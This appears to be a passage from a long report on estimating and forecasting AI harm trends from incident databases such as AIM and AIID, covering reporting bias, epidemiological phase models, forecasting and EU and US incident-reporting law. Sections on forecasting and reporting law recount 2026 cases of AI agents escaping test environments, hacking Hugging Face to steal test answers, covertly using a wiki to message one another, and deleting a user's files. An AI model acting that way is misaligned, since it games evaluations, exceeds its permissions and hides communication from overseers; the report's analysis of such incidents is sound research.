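Researchers only need to know how reporting changed to tell whether total harm rose, but they also need to know exposure to tell whether AI became safer to use. The formula leaves out false alarms and duplicates, so the count will also rise if a monitor splits more incidents into duplicate records as coverage grows.

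No single exposure figure suits a monitor that counts robotaxi crashes, fake adverts and wrongful arrests together. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a blog post from December 2026, reports that the share of firms using AI rose 2.3-fold, from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. If AIM's count had grown steadily from 2022 to 2025, it would also have risen 2.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, which might suggest that risk per use hadn't changed. But firms that already used AI may have started using it much more. Mengesha and colleagues estimate a faster rise in chatbot use, with the number of Americans using chatbots each week growing sevenfold, from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

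Changes in reporting are even harder to measure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI incidents with AI use and finds that incidents have fallen relative to use. It describes two opposite biases in AIID, one of the index's sources. Public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, but each incident gets less coverage as AI becomes routine. According to the paper, the second effect is probably much stronger. If so, AIID's count understates the growth in harm, and some of the decline in the paper's index relative to AI use may come from missed incidents rather than safer AI.

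One option is to calculate a range instead of a single answer. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests using bounds developed by Manski to show how far unreported incidents could change a result. Suppose a database records 100 harms in one year and 350 in a later year, and all we know is that between 50% and 90% of harms go unreported. The true number would then be between 200 and 1,000 in the first year and between 700 and 3,500 in the second, so the change could be anything from a 30% fall to a 17.5-fold rise. If we also know that the reporting probability changed by a factor of at most 1.5 in either direction, the range narrows to a rise of between 2.3-fold and 5.3-fold. Knowing that reporting was fairly stable can therefore be more useful for estimating a trend than knowing exactly how many harms went unreported.

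### The break in AIM's series

AIM also switched from its older classifier to LLMs in November 2024, which can distort a comparison of 2022 with 2025. If the LLMs accept 40% more events from the same news, the real rise in reported incidents and hazards is 2.5-fold rather than 3.5-fold. If they accept fewer, the real rise is more than 3.5-fold.

Comparing older analyses with newer figures needs particular care. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) used AIM data up to October 2024, found about 20 entries a month in 2018, and projected the series to 2030. The OECD's figure for 2025 is 16 times the paper's figure for 2018, but an unknown part of this rise may come from the new classifier.

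The OECD's relabelling of its older entries may not make the series fully consistent. Its methodology page refers to "historical incidents and hazards, collected prior to November 2024", which suggests that the OECD is rechecking events already in AIM rather than those the old classifier rejected. If so, relabelling will remove false alarms from the earlier years but won't recover missed incidents, so growth will look too steep. The OECD doesn't say how much of the work it has finished, so researchers who download AIM's data in different months may get different counts for the same years.

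Researchers could measure the break fairly easily by running both classifiers on the same few months of news. If the old one found 200 events and the new one 280, they could multiply the older counts by 1.4. The OECD would need to repeat this test whenever it changes the models or their instructions.

### A public-health approach

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate trends from late and incomplete reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply some epidemiological methods to AIID, making up to three corrections before they look for a trend.

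The first correction, called nowcasting, accounts for late reports. For self-driving cars, the mean delay between an incident and its reports was 170 days. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports must raise the mean. According to this curve, about 74% of reports appear within three months. If AIID has three incidents from a month that ended three months ago, the corrected estimate is 3/0.74, or about four. Nowcasting can't do much for self-driving cars, because it leaves counts of zero unchanged and 57% of the months had no incidents.

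They then divide by exposure, such as miles driven. The third correction is for media attention, which they measure by how often people search for a topic on Google. They apply it only to deepfakes, because they think bursts of attention to car crashes are too short to distort the series. This correction could remove some real harm from the estimate, since serious incidents also make people search.

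Finally, they assign each month to one of six phases, modelled on those of an epidemic:

- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion and unmitigated
- endemic and unmitigated, with harm at a steady high level
- endemic and mitigated
- rare and mitigated

The rules classify each month mainly by whether it is above or below the series' own average and whether the trend is rising. A month without incidents is placed in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, even if it comes just after a fatal crash. This phase is meant for harms that nobody has observed yet, but 73 of the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025 fell into it.

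### Comparing AIID with mandatory crash reports

Self-driving cars are a good test case because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with AIID, which had 75 self-driving car incidents drawn from 565 reports.

| From January 2019 to February 2025 | AIID | California's records |
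|---|---|---|
| Most events in a month | 4 | 22 |
| Share of months without any | 54% | 0% |
| Abrupt changes detected | 3 | 5 |

The monthly counts from AIID and California had a correlation of only 0.12, so one explains less than 2% of the variation in the other. Allowing for a delay of up to six months didn't produce a significant correlation. Only two of the abrupt changes occurred in both series. AIID's series showed no abrupt change in early 2020, when the pandemic probably interrupted testing, or in August 2023.

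The two series also led to different phases. They agreed in 15.3% of months, while chance alone would give 9.7%, so Cohen's kappa was

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062$$

This is barely better than chance, but some of the disagreement comes from the rules. California had at least one collision every month, so the series couldn't agree in the 46 months when AIID had no incidents. They agreed in 13 of the other 39, or a third. (These figures add up to 85 months, as the paper states, although there are only 74 months between the dates it gives.)

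The two sources also cover different events. AIID's incidents include crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas, which Abraham and colleagues don't consider autonomous because a human driver supervises them. It would be fairer to compare California's records only with AIID's incidents involving driverless test cars in that state. The correlation might still be weak, since newspapers seldom report minor collisions, but the published result probably makes AIID look worse than it is.

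Between December 2020 and November 2024, AIID's monthly count was almost flat while companies drove many more miles, so incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing deployment, rather than growing risk, explains the number of incidents. But the decline wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.274), meaning a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant.

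### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub as a stand-in for exposure. GitHub is a site where programmers share code and can "star" projects that interest them. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools, halving each star's weight for every 24 months of age.

They analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. After correcting for this measure of exposure and for Google searches, they found a lasting rise in March 2022, although the raw count didn't surge until 2023. They classified the 60 months before the rise as dormant and the 43 months from then on as "endemic and unmitigated".

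The result held when Abraham and colleagues changed the weight of older stars and several statistical settings. But every version used GitHub stars, so these checks can't show whether stars are a good measure of exposure. A programmer may star a tool and never use it, while a scammer may make thousands of videos with a commercial app that isn't on GitHub. The March 2022 date for the change is also doubtful. Abraham and colleagues link the change to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both seem to have appeared in 2023, which would fit the surge in the raw count better. In March 2022, AIID had so few deepfake incidents that one or two could have made a difference.

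The correction for late reports may also be too small. Since 2021 the median delay for deepfakes has been one day, but this seems to be the time until an article appears, not until AIID adds the incident. Atherton's search of Balkan news in early 2026 found deepfakes from 2023 and 2024 that would have been missing from this analysis.

Even the name of the phase was partly a judgement. The original six-phase rules classified the months since March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated". Abraham and colleagues changed "mitigated" to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the risk from deepfakes at a structural level.

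### Why Abraham and colleagues want expert panels

Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistical models alone were inadequate, and that experts should use them as one input when declaring which phase a harm has reached. A model can detect an increase in crashes, but it doesn't account for a company having just started driving in a new city, or for whether anyone is able to respond. For example, Uber suspended its tests at once after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, but nobody can recall deepfake software that thousands of anonymous people have already copied.

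They also worry about trends being declared informally. In early 2026, AIID published a blog post stating that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. A judgment from a panel that publishes its reasons would be a better basis for such headlines.

To show how experts might reason, Abraham and colleagues read AIID's reports on self-driving cars, excluding Teslas. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the number of crashes depends mainly on miles driven. They identified three turning points in California: the first Waymo incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion by June 2022, and its withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. They write that these events included two of the most important changes in California's records.

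This is weak evidence for panels, because the researchers did the exercise themselves and presumably already knew what California's records showed. Their main assumption also rules out that a company's cars have become more dangerous per mile, which is the change regulators would most want to detect. A more convincing test would give several experts only AIID's reports and then compare their answers with the mandatory records.

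### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with that of Abraham and colleagues, avoid looking for one trend in a broad category. They start with a precise question in four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. Harm per use has risen if harm grew faster than exposure, and fallen if it grew more slowly. This gives four possible trajectories:

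| | Harm per use falls | Harm per use rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

"Mitigating" doesn't mean that there is less harm. If exposure triples and harm per use halves, total harm still rises by 50%.

The best evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. If there isn't one, researchers combine indirect figures, or else ask experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, Mengesha and colleagues call the trend "unclassifiable". Incident databases mostly give a minimum for the amount of harm.

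Comparing two periods cancels out a constant bias. If a database catches 1% of cases in both years, its growth rate is still right. But the bias doesn't cancel if journalists suddenly become more interested in a subject, as they did with chatbots and suicide. The comparison can also miss changes within a period. It would have missed the Loss of Control Observatory's 4.9-fold rise and later fall if both had happened within one period.

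### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is an estimate of how often chatbots respond harmfully to Americans seeking support about suicide or self-harm. The growth from 2024 to 2025 depends greatly on what one counts.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 | 9.6-fold |
| Individual cases in AIM | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Matching incidents in AIID | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
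| Individual cases in AIID | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| Harm count in AIID, as estimated by an LLM | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000-fold |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |

Two of the 12 incidents account for almost all of the large rise in AIID's harm count. One is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms. Both describe many people, so the LLM gave them very large numbers. Another of the 12 is a general warning from the American Psychological Association, and three report safety tests. The software Mengesha and colleagues designed should not estimate a trend from a database with fewer than three matches in either year, so AIID alone couldn't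 have supported one.

They base their classification on the last two rows instead. Harm grew 1.7-fold and exposure threefold, so harm per conversation fell by a little over 40%. Chatbots responded badly in about 60% of these conversations in 2024 and 33% in 2025. They therefore classify the trajectory as "mitigating", even though there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations.

To express their uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew many random sets of values from these ranges and classified each one. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

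The 58.6% is easy to misread. With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the random draws and rises in about 14%. The method treats the difference, 68%, as its confidence in the direction of the trend and assigns the remaining 32% to "unclassifiable". But under the researchers' assumptions, the chance that chatbots became safer per conversation is about 82%.

The random draws vary the four estimates independently, which is a weakness because harm and exposure both depend on the number of users. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad responses. If their user numbers are too high, harm and exposure are both too high, and harm per conversation doesn't change. That rate depends instead on the share of bad responses, which comes from OpenAI's own tests. Mengesha and colleagues read OpenAI's charts as showing that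 ChatGPT responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The trend is clear if OpenAI's tests are accurate and other companies' chatbots improved as much. If those chatbots didn't improve, the estimate is too optimistic, especially for 2025, when OpenAI had a smaller share of users. An average could also hide a worsening trend among teenagers or users of companion chatbots. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing these groups separately.

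### Where the data allow an answer

The evidence is better for self-driving vehicle crashes, because American companies have to report many of them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimated that the vehicles drove 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles, and they gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

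The mileage for 2025 is the weakest part of this estimate. Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated it from Waymo's mileage, assuming that Waymo accounts for 58.5% of the industry's total, the average of its share of miles (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). Using either figure alone would put the 2025 rate between about 4.4 and 7.5 crashes per million miles, still below the 2024 rate. This is stronger evidence of a decline than Abraham and colleagues could get from AIID's few incidents, but it covers different years and doesn't compare the vehicles with human drivers.

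Mengesha and colleagues mostly abstain from classifying trends in deliberate harms, because nobody records failed attempts. For example, they couldn't classify the trend in AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while those in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of the firm was unknown in most cases, so the fall may not be real.

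Mengesha and colleagues also abstain on deepfake investment scams. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but nobody knows how many people scammers tried to deceive. Mengesha and colleagues think attempts probably grew faster than losses, which would make the trajectory "mitigating". Abraham and colleagues, looking at deepfakes in general, chose "endemic and unmitigated". The categories aren't identical, but the judgments differ mainly because Abraham and colleagues were willing to use GitHub stars as a measure of exposure. Since stars are such a poor measure of how many deepfakes people make, abstaining seems the better choice.

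## Forecasting AI harms from incident data

People use "forecasting" for three tasks: projecting how many entries a database will add, estimating the chance that a known harm will start to spread, and anticipating harms that nobody has seen yet. Projecting entries is the easiest to do and to check. But the number of entries also depends on journalists, editors and software, so even an accurate projection can be wrong about harm.

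### Projecting the number of entries

Exponential smoothing is a standard way to project a series. It keeps a running estimate of the current level and updates it with each new count:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

Here $y_t$ is the newest count, $\ell_t$ is the updated estimate, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newest count. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the newest count has a weight of 50%, the one before it 25%, the one before that 12.5%, and so on.

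For example, AIID's editors added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 in the three after that, according to Atherton. If the estimate starts at 108 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, it moves to 108.5 and then to about 128, which is the forecast for August to October. That forecast was too low. AIID's numbering rose from 1618 at the end of July to at least 1853 by early December, a rate of at least 170 incidents every three months.

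The simple version also forecasts 128 for every later quarter. A forecaster who expects growth has to add a trend, usually a smoothed average of recent changes. The further ahead the forecast goes, the more it depends on that trend.

Manuel Cebrian, Emilia Gómez and David Fernández Llorca applied exponential smoothing to AIM in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, published in January 2025. Their data ran from January 2018 to October 2024. They produced three scenarios for 2030:

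| Scenario | Assumption | Incidents and hazards a month by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Unchecked adoption of AI | Over 2,500 |
| Average case | Regulation slows growth but doesn't stop it | About 1,000 |
| Best case | Strong oversight, with a decline after 2025 | Possibly below the 2024 level |

The data can't show which scenario is likely. Smoothing extends a past pattern, and AIM's counts contain no information about how they would change under strong oversight. The end of 2030 is also 74 months after the data stop, almost as long as the 82 months the data cover. If the estimated month-to-month change in the monthly count is off by 10 entries, the forecast for December 2030 is off by 740.

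Even in the worst case, growth slows down. In these data, the count rose from about 20 a month in 2018 to more than 500 in late 2023, or roughly 80% a year. Reaching the worst case of 2,500 a month by the end of 2030 would require growth of only 26% a year from 500. Cebrian and colleagues don't give the scenarios probabilities, and the scenarios cover a decline, moderate growth and rapid growth, so almost any outcome would match one of them.

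To show that intervention can work, Cebrian and colleagues also projected the number of "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safeguards. These prompts became less common after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2023, while the projection without the update kept rising. But the data cover only a year, and the rise might have stopped anyway as the novelty wore off. The update was also one company's technical fix, so its effect is weak evidence of how regulation would affect AI incidents overall.

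### Checking the projection against AIM

AIM's later figures don't continue the series that Cebrian and colleagues used. In the table, the 2022 and 2025 averages come from the OECD. The early 2020 and early 2024 figures come from a Statista chart summarised in Zero Hedge's *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket*, and the January 2026 figure comes from Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The last row is based on AIM's total, which the OECD gave as about 18,935 when the newest entry was from 10 November 2026 and about 19,660 when it was from 5 December.

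| Period | Monthly count in the projection's data | Monthly count in later AIM figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 20 | – |
| Early 2020 | – | About 50 |
| 2022 | – | 92 |
| Late 2023 | Over 500 | – |
| Early 2024 | Up to 844 | Over 200 |
| 2025 | – | 324 |
| January 2026 | – | 435 |
| November to December 2026 | – | About 870 |

The two columns differ by a factor of up to four for early 2024. The most likely reason is that the OECD has since used LLMs to relabel older entries and removed many of them. The Statista chart may also count something narrower, since Zero Hedge's summary refers to "content incidents". Either way, the series that Cebrian and colleagues extended no longer seems to exist in AIM.

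If the worst case grew 26% a year from 500 entries a month at the end of 2023, it would reach about 700 in mid-2025 and 1,000 at the end of 2026. AIM's count was less than half the worst case in 2025 but close to it by late 2026. Checking the projection at only one of these dates could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion, since it would have seemed alarmist in 2025 but might seem prescient now.

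If the old counts were two to four times as high as the new ones, today's 870 a month would be about 1,700 to 3,500 on the old scale. AIM's count could therefore be well short of the worst case for 2030 or already past it. The 870 may also include older events that the OECD added late.

The comparison shows that recorded entries have grown quickly since the LLMs took over in November 2024. Someone could test the forecasting method by fitting it to AIM's current figures up to October 2024, forecasting the next two years, and comparing its errors with those of a forecast of no change. The test would be fair only if the OECD had relabelled the older data consistently.

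A forecast of the number of incident reports can be useful even if it is a poor measure of harm. Cebrian and colleagues used their forecast to argue that supervisory bodies will receive more reports than they can handle. An agency that has to read every report needs to know how many will arrive, regardless of whether an increase comes from more harm or more journalism.

### Google Flu Trends

The best-documented failure in predicting harm from public attention is Google Flu Trends. Launched in 2008, it used people's searches to estimate how many Americans had flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published figures based on doctor visits, but these were typically two weeks old.

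To build Google Flu Trends, Google's researchers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many terms, some were bound to match the flu season by chance. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues recount in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the developers had to remove terms about high school basketball, whose season is also in winter. Flu Trends then missed the swine flu pandemic of 2009, which began outside the usual flu season, and Google revised the model.

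The revised model made the opposite mistake, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, it estimated more than twice as many flu-related doctor visits as the CDC did. Lazer and colleagues found that a simple projection from the CDC's delayed figures had an average error 36% smaller than Google's. Combining the two sources made the error 52% smaller than Google's, so the searches contained useful information.

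Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search engine were partly to blame. For example, Google began to suggest related searches, which could increase searches for flu treatments even if no more people were ill. News about a bad flu season may also have led healthy people to search. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

Incident counts have the same weaknesses. A new classifier can change AIM's count much as new search suggestions changed Google's data, and a famous lawsuit can lead journalists to look for similar cases. AI harms are also harder to predict than flu, which returns every winter and has decades of records.

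Forecasters should therefore check whether news improves on a simple projection from direct records, even when those records are late. For robotaxis, they could start with last year's mandatory crash reports and use news to adjust for what has happened since. Deepfake scams have no equivalent of the CDC's figures, so a forecast could be twice the true number for years without anyone finding out.

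### The chance that a harm starts to spread

Forecasters can also predict a harm's phase, such as rare, expanding or endemic, instead of its exact count. Abraham and colleagues propose a transition matrix, a table that gives the probability that a harm in each phase will stay there or move to another phase over a fixed period. In their hypothetical example, a rare harm has a 65% chance of staying rare and a 30% chance of entering rapid expansion, which leaves 5% for later phases.

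The matrix below simplifies their six phases to three and assumes a period of one year. The first row follows their example, and the rest is invented.

| Phase this year | Rare next year | Expanding next year | Endemic next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| Expanding | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Endemic | 0% | 10% | 90% |

To forecast two years ahead, one adds up the possible routes. A harm that is rare now can be expanding in two years if it stays rare and then expands, expands and keeps expanding, or becomes endemic and then returns to expansion:

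$$0.65 \times 0.30 + 0.30 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.38$$

The same calculation gives a 42% chance that it is still rare and a 20% chance that it is endemic. The calculation assumes that a harm's future depends only on its current phase. A harm that has been rare for ten years would be as likely to spread as one that appeared last month, and crashes would be as likely to spread as deepfakes in the same phase.

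To estimate a transition matrix from real data, researchers would count how often harms moved from each phase to the next. If 6 of 20 rare harms expanded within a year, the estimate would be 30%, but the true probability could be from about 12% to 54%. Estimating the probability to within five percentage points would take about 320 cases, each a different harm or the same harm in a different year. Even if all 24 subdomains in MIT's taxonomy began every year in the rare phase and changed independently, collecting them would take about 13 years.

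Existing data fall far short of this. Abraham and colleagues studied two kinds of harm, and their deepfake series changed phase only once, from dormant to endemic after 60 months. One change in 60 months suggests an 18% chance of such a change per year, but the data are compatible with anything from under 1% to about 67%. The series also never entered their "active outbreak" phase, so it can't be used to estimate how long an outbreak lasts.

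Wrong labels would make a harm appear to change phase when it hadn't. If a harm stayed rare for ten years but 10% of its monthly labels were wrong at random, it would appear to leave the rare phase about 11 times. This is a serious problem for AIID's data on self-driving cars, where the phases agreed with those from California's crash records barely more often than they would by chance. A usable matrix would need exposure data for each harm and phases that researchers had checked against direct records.

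Abraham and colleagues made one forecast with real data. Under their rules, self-driving car incidents were in rapid expansion in February 2025, and a statistical model called ARIMA(0,1,1) predicted a return to "endemic and mitigated". But its forecasts match those from simple exponential smoothing, so they are flat unless the forecaster adds a constant trend. Since the rules require a rising trend for rapid expansion, a flat forecast will predict the end of any expansion, even if incidents are still increasing.

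### Anticipating harms that nobody has reported

Neither projected counts nor phases can reveal a new kind of harm, because both start with an already defined category. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method for classifying trends won't identify new ways AI causes harm. Some researchers have instead used LLMs to suggest what might go wrong with a technology.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) compared prompted models with models fine-tuned on news passages that described AI technologies and their effects. The researchers judged the generated impacts on coherence, granularity (level of detail), relevance and plausibility. All the approaches did well, with fairly small differences between them.

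*Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3 and the much smaller Mistral-7B on a diverse sample of news articles. It compared their output with that of GPT-4 and a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B generated descriptions of impacts that were similar in quality to GPT-4's, so an organisation could run such a tool cheaply on its own computers.

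These scores measure whether the suggestions are sensible, not whether the suggested harms later occur. "A chatbot could give dangerous medical advice" is coherent, relevant and plausible, but newspapers have already reported such cases, so it isn't much of a prediction. Judges may give higher plausibility scores to familiar harms than to the surprising ones a forecaster most wants to find.

A better test would use a model trained only on text from before some date. Researchers could give a model with no data after 2022 a description of coding agents, ask it to list possible harms, and check whether the list includes anything like the events of 2026. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations, and Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine edit. If the model listed 50 harms and 10 later occurred,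 its precision would be 20%. If those 10 were among 15 new kinds of harm that people eventually documented, its recall would be 67%. Newer models would probably write better lists than GPT-4, but they are harder to test this way because their training data covers more of the outcomes.

A model fine-tuned on news may also miss impacts that the news doesn't cover. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* found that some impacts discussed in research were missing from its news sample. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* warns that people may think less critically if they treat a model's list of impacts as complete. The lists seem most useful as prompts for experts, who can easily discard bad suggestions.

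### Forecasting questions about incident counts

Forecasting websites ask people to predict events and later score their answers. They seem to have few, if any, questions that resolve on AIM's or AIID's counts. Among the nearest examples, Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025) asks whether such a list will exist on 1 January 2030, and 37 forecasters gave it a 58.5% chance. *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, on a play-money market, asks which kinds of incident will happen, such as blackmail involving an AI system, and excludes accidents caused by an operator's or driver's error. A commenter objected to its requirement that AI be "directly and unambiguously" responsible, since the answer would depend so much on who was judging.

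Someone still has to decide what goes into a count, even though it looks more objective. According to Help Net Security, AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Two cases could decide a question about whether the 2025 total would exceed 360, and Atherton's search of Balkan news alone added more than two from earlier years. Anyone can submit old cases to AIID, so a forecaster with money at stake could also help to raise the total. The question would have to specify whether it counts events that happened in 2025 or records that editors added in 2025, and on what date to check.

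AIM's counts can change without any human decision about a particular case. Help Net Security reports 435 incidents for January 2026, while Zero Hedge's summary gives nearly 500. If both describe the same series, a forecasting question on whether AIM would list more than 450 incidents that month could resolve either way, depending on when someone checked. Forecasters might then do best by guessing when the OECD would change its software.

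Freezing the classifier and saving a copy of the data on a fixed date would solve some of these problems, but the answer would still depend on news coverage. A better question would use direct records, such as the number of crashes per million miles that companies report for driverless vehicles in 2027. The question would need to specify the reporting rules and the mileage source in advance, because a regulator can change what counts as a reportable crash. Forecasters could then use AIM and AIID as evidence without being scored on what the databases happened to include.

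## How regulators, researchers and companies use the data

The European Union and some American states now require AI companies to report the most serious AI harms, so regulators are starting to receive direct records of them. The public sees almost none of these reports, and the laws don't cover many of the harms that reach the news. Officials and researchers therefore still need news and other public text, but the quality they need depends on how they use it.

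### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models behind products such as ChatGPT. Under Article 73, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
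- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The American state laws cover only developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
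| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers | The state | 72 hours |

A voluntary EU code of practice makes Article 55 more precise. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, companies that sign the code have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm.

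The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems but not Article 73, which is in a different chapter. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the postponed rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions like Article 73 have applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 may have little practical effect before December 2027. Article 55, which the delay doesn't affect, has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

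The European duty to report could be broad. According to Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 treats an indirect causal link as enough. For example, a provider would have to report a case where its AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses a harmful treatment.

The American laws are much narrower. California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a "critical safety incident", according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025)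 reports that China also has a mandate for general-purpose AI, although Mengesha and colleagues don't include it in their survey of such laws.

None of the European or American laws requires anyone to publish the reports. European authorities must keep what they receive confidential, but the AI Office must publish its decisions when it finds that a company broke the rules or when it accepts binding commitments from a company. The public may therefore hear about an incident only if it leads to a formal decision or a journalist finds out about it.

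### Harms that the legal reports leave out

Two incidents in 2026 tested these laws. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena think the state laws arguably didn't require a report, because nobody was injured, it is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and a limited theft of data may not show a higher risk of catastrophe. They object that a company would often have to investigate to settle such points, when the report is supposed to prompt the investigation.

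Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required a report of this incident, which OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office. But they warn that the Act may not cover future cases. Article 55 applies once a company has put a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an unreleased internal one. The agents also used GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, which may be why this case counted. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

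In the other incident, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers made this public. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although Reuters found that its leaders had known for weeks. The Commission later said OpenAI had filed a report, but wouldn't say when. The Next Web points out that the code of practice sets no obvious deadline for reporting such a case, because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm.

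The next table applies the AI Act to types of case from the news or the databases, assuming they happened in the EU after all the rules had taken effect. The answers are an interpretation of the Act's text, and a court might disagree.

| Case | Would the Act require a report? |
|---|---|
| A benefits agency's algorithm wrongly accuses families of fraud | Yes, if it breaches their fundamental rights |
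| A hiring tool ranks women lower | Yes, for the same reason |
| A coding agent deletes a customer's database | Perhaps, if the harm to property is "serious" |
| A robotaxi narrowly misses a toddler | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A lawyer files citations that a chatbot invented | Probably not |
| Scammers use a fake video of a doctor to sell pills | Probably not, and the tool's maker may never hear of it |

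Public text is therefore most useful for near misses, scams and everyday failures by general-purpose tools. The legal reports should be more useful for hiring and credit decisions, which rarely make the news. The two sources together would still leave gaps, because a provider can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

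### Checking what companies tell investors

The most detailed use of the incident databases so far concerns corporate disclosure. Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues asked whether companies had warned of the kinds of harm that their AI systems later caused.

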